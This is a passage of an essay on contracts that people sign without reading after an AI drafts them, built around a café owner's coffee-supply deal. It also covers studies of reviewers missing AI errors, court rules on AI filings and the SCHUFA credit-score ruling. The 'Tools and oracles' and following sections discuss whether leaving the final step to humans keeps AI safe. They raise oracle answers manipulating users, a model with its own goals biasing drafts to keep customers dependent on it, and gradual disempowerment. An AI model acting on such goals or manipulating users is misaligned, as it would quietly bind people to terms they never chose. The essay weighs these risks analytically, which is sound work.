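A client who relies on a lawyer may pass the test without opening the document. If the draft had contained a 60-month renewal, the lawyer would have struck it out or asked about it, so the refusal would have come through someone the client chose for that purpose. If the lawyer pastes in an AI draft unread, the client loses that check without knowing it. An AI reader could take the lawyer's place, but only if the owner tells it about the one-year deal and it reliably catches the conflict.

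Someone who signs a blank form fails the test for every clause added later, because the signer had no text to refuse. The signer has decided only whom to trust, and perhaps within what limits, so courts look at the authority the signer gave. The café owner had more control, because there was a finished text to read before signing, but did not use it.

People can also fail the test because they don't care about a term. A reader who sees 4% interest on late payments and would have accepted 5% has considered the clause and found it unimportant, which is different from never having seen it. Failing the test also doesn't release anyone from a contract. The test shows which terms the signer's judgment affected, and a court may enforce the others for reasons such as reliance and certainty.

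### Clicking like a machine

Frischmann and Selinger think online contracts have made automatic agreement normal. A typical sign-up screen shows a button and a link to pages of terms that no sensible person would read. People click the button when it appears, acting like "simple stimulus-response machines". Each click is rational, but repetition makes clicking a habit, which people carry from websites to phones and televisions. An automatic click fails the test for every clause, since people would click the same way whatever the terms were.

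People signed contracts unread long before the internet, but Frischmann and Selinger argue that buyers of houses and insurance still deliberated about the price. Many online services seem free, so users have nothing to deliberate about, even though they give up data and legal rights. Some people told Frischmann and Selinger that they had once decided, as a strategy, to click through and wait for bad news, but they couldn't recall when they had decided this.

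Barnett compares an unread signature to the friend's sealed envelope. Frischmann and Selinger call the comparison excellent, but they doubt that a conditioned click expresses trust in anyone. Some users may find the button annoying.

Their account is more a hypothesis than a finding, because they found few published studies of how companies design contract screens and relied partly on informal conversations with designers and lawyers. Their account also fits a free app better than the café, where the owner had a price to think about.

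Under the objective theory of contract, outward signs of assent are enough, so a considered click and a reflexive one count the same. In a Jotwell review, Nancy Kim discusses John Linarelli's observation that the theory resembles the Turing test, in which a machine passes if an interrogator can't tell its answers from a person's.

### How well people check AI drafts

Some signers check what an AI has written for them, and several recent studies measure how much they catch. The clearest studies come from medicine, where doctors use AI to draft replies to patients' messages and then approve the drafts.

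PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI drafts for 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Only one doctor sent no faulty replies, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

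These doctors had expert knowledge and were looking at short messages, while the café owner has no legal training and a 6,000-word contract to read. But the study was small, no real patient was waiting for an answer, and the owner knows the coffee deal better than anyone except the roaster.

Checking can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor correcting such a note can often compare it with a conversation they remember. The owner could likewise compare clause 31 with the deal they shook hands on. The review adds that omissions are harder to catch.

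*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives more direct evidence that comparing a draft with its source matters. In its experiments, reviewers (apparently AI models) checked drafts, some of which contained a figure that a line in the source material showed to be wrong. All 20 reviews that looked up such a line corrected the figure, and none of the 16 that let the error through had looked. The paper's model of how much a reviewer checks also predicts that a reviewer who overrates the drafter will check less and miss more.

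Laypeople may not check AI legal advice at all. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyzes 153 Reddit accounts of using AI for legal problems and 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority compared several models' answers, and some asked other Reddit users before acting. Most accounts didn't mention any checking, and the paper concludes that people acted because the advice sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. Some people may have checked without mentioning it, so the true share who checked is probably higher.

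### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that AI often has negligible net value for lawyers because the more efficiently it produces work, the more they must verify by hand. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj adds that mistakes do clients more harm as lawyers come to trust the tools, which makes checking even more important. Writing about contracts, Mik argues that language models reduce the time it takes to create text but not to read it.

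Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that Yuvaraj presents no new data and that lawyers adopt AI only for particular parts of their work. There is now some evidence of the problem in medicine. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. According to C4TBH's summary, editing an AI draft could take longer than writing the reply from scratch, and the drafts often contained errors and unnecessary details.

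Using AI saves the time the work would have taken without it, minus the time spent on the request and on checking. Suppose the owner could write a one-page agreement in 30 minutes. Asking the AI takes one minute and reading its draft takes 25, so the owner saves four minutes and gets a much longer contract than needed. An owner who would otherwise have paid a lawyer $600 saves $575 after spending $25 worth of time on reading, but doesn't get the lawyer's judgment.

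Yuvaraj's argument is therefore strongest for lawyers, who could have written the document and must take responsibility for every line. For laypeople, AI drafting can be worthwhile even if they check the whole draft. But the owner who would have written one page saves far more time by not reading the draft, and so has a reason to treat the signature as a formality.

Skipping the check makes sense if errors are rare enough. To establish that they are, *Counting the Bandages* proposes that someone first inspect about 3/*q* drafts of the same kind and find no errors, where *q* is the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. (If the true rate were *q*, that many drafts would all be free of errors only about 5% of the time.) For the café, *q* is the break-even chance of 0.5% worked out earlier, assuming that a reader would always find the clause and get it removed. The rule then requires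 about 600 drafts without an error. A café owner has only one draft, but an AI company or a trade association could inspect 600.

### Signatures on court filings

Courts treat a signature on a legal filing differently from a signature on a contract. *From Process to Evidence* describes a model rule that New York's court system issued in 2026 and that individual judges may adopt. Under the rule, anyone who files papers prepared with AI, including people without a lawyer, must review them carefully and make sure they contain no invented cases. Their signature certifies that they did, and they risk a penalty if they didn't.

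A California appeal court applied a similar principle in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen* in July 2026, as Reason reports. A lawyer used AI to add quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial, and he asked his paralegal to check them. She thought he had already checked them, and the brief reached the court with fictitious quotations. The court ordered him to pay $1,500 and said his plan would have been improper even if she had checked the quotations, because lawyers must read the cases they cite.

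Contract law holds signers to a text whether or not they read it, while these courts penalize signers for not reading. The difference makes sense because a brief makes claims about the law, and if they are false, the judge and the other side waste time finding out. A contract clause isn't true or false in that way, and in variant 1 clause 31 hurts the owner, who failed to read it, so fining the owner as well would achieve little.

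Variant 2 is closer to a court filing because the roaster sends out an unread text that can harm someone else. A rule requiring suppliers to certify that they have read their own terms would be easier to justify than a similar rule for their customers.

Penalties seem to encourage checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-generated briefs because the consequences of being caught are worse than the effort of checking. Yet *From Process to Evidence* cites a database of more than 2,293 incidents involving material invented by AI. In one case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm's written policy required independent verification, but one of its lawyers filed invented material anyway.

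The article warns that a lawyer may fulfil the duty to review "in form only", because a certificate doesn't show whether the review was any good. If a contract included a similar statement, such as "I have read and understood these terms", people would probably sign that unread too, much as the manager in the Australian vaccine case ignored a request to read the conditions.

### A score that counts as a decision

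European judges have gone further and looked past the person who formally made a decision. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to delete some that she said was wrong. It gave her the score and a rough account of its method, but kept the details secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

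The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly, with some exceptions. SCHUFA, which produced the credit score, could have avoided those rules if only the lender had made a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on that finding, and whether a score could be a decision was less clear than whether the other conditions applied.

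The Court also reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would have left a practical gap in the law's protection. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the bank's decision, and the bank generally couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The café contract has a similar gap. In variant 2, the roaster can't explain why clause 31 is there, and the AI company has never heard of the deal. The ruling supports the authorship argument's premise that the last human to act isn't always the one who decides the outcome. The bank refused when the score was low, the owner signed what the AI had written, and neither added much judgment.

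But the Court was interpreting one article of a data protection statute, which is meant to protect people like OQ from how others use their data. In variant 1, the owner chose to rely on the AI and could have checked its work. The Court also treated the decision as SCHUFA's, not the software's. By analogy, the ruling could support giving an AI company more duties, but not treating its model as a responsible party.

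### Tools and oracles

AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI from causing serious harm, have debated how much protection comes from leaving the final step to a human. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people could build advanced AI as a tool instead of an agent. His example was Google Maps, which plans and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a related design, an "oracle" that only answers questions.

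Both designs are attractive because a system that only produces text can't do anything in the world until a human acts on the text, and the human can decline. Bostrom didn't think this made an oracle safe, because people could misuse it and its answers might manipulate them.

The café's chatbot was a tool in this sense, since it did not sign, send or pay for anything. A human took every step that had legal effect, yet a 24-month renewal that no human had considered became part of a signed contract. Having a human take these steps protects people only from outputs they would actually refuse, and the owner would not have refused clause 31.

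Karnofsky could reply that the owner misused the tool. The tool he described would also show its user a plan's likely results and the alternatives, so it was meant for someone who looks before acting. That is a fair defence of the design, but a claim that such systems are safe also has to cover how people use them. Almost nobody opens standard terms, most of the doctors in the simulation missed planted errors, and checking uses up some of the time the tool saves. An owner who signs every draft unread gives up little by letting an agent accept the terms directly, as in variant 3, so a tool can become an agent without anyone redesigning it.

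An unread contract is not evidence that the chatbot that drafted it had goals. Clause 31 helped the roaster, whom the chatbot had no reason to favour, and the same term could have been chosen at random. If a model did have a goal, its additions would probably push in a consistent direction over many contracts, for example towards keeping customers dependent on the model. Even that would be weak evidence, because a model trained mostly on suppliers' forms might favour suppliers without having any goal. The café's case does show that a system with goals of its own could affect people's obligations through text that nobody checks.

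Contracts are also a mild case. The owner may have months to discover the clause, the roaster may agree to drop it, and a court can sometimes correct the document. Someone who runs AI-written software without reading it, or follows an AI's instructions in a chemistry lab, may have no chance to correct a mistake.

### Many signers and one model

Suppose 10,000 café owners ask the same chatbot for a one-year supply agreement and sign what it writes. If 5% of the drafts contain the 24-month renewal, 500 cafés have committed to another $48,000 each, or $24 million altogether. If an update to the model makes that renewal standard in its drafts, the total could approach $480 million, even if nobody at the AI company had considered coffee supply contracts.

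A trade association's standard form also gives thousands of businesses the same terms. But the association adopts its form deliberately, its members can read it and complain, and the text stays the same until someone changes it. A chatbot's default terms are harder to notice, because each café owner receives a contract that looks as if it was written for their café alone.

Using a different chatbot may not help much, because models from different companies tend to fill gaps in the same way. Bostrom suggested asking several oracle AIs the same question and trusting the answer only if they agree, but agreement is weak evidence if they share the same tendencies.

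If a default term becomes common, that could also change the standard courts use to judge it. If thousands of coffee contracts contain a 24-month renewal, a roaster can argue that the term is customary in the trade, even if it began as an unlucky choice. Later models will also learn from those contracts.

Arbel and Hoffman partly share the worry that many sensible uses of AI could add up to a bad result. They cite work by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose influence by handing over one function after another, even if no AI seeks power. Leaving contract terms to AI would be a small example. This is still speculation, because nobody seems to have measured how often chatbots add long renewals to short deals.

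One advantage of shared defaults is that a single correction can fix them for everyone. An AI company, a regulator or a small-business group could send a chatbot the owner's 20-word prompt 1,000 times and count how many drafts include a renewal clause. If too many did, the AI company could change the chatbot so that it prompts users to specify what should happen at the end of the year before drafting the contract.
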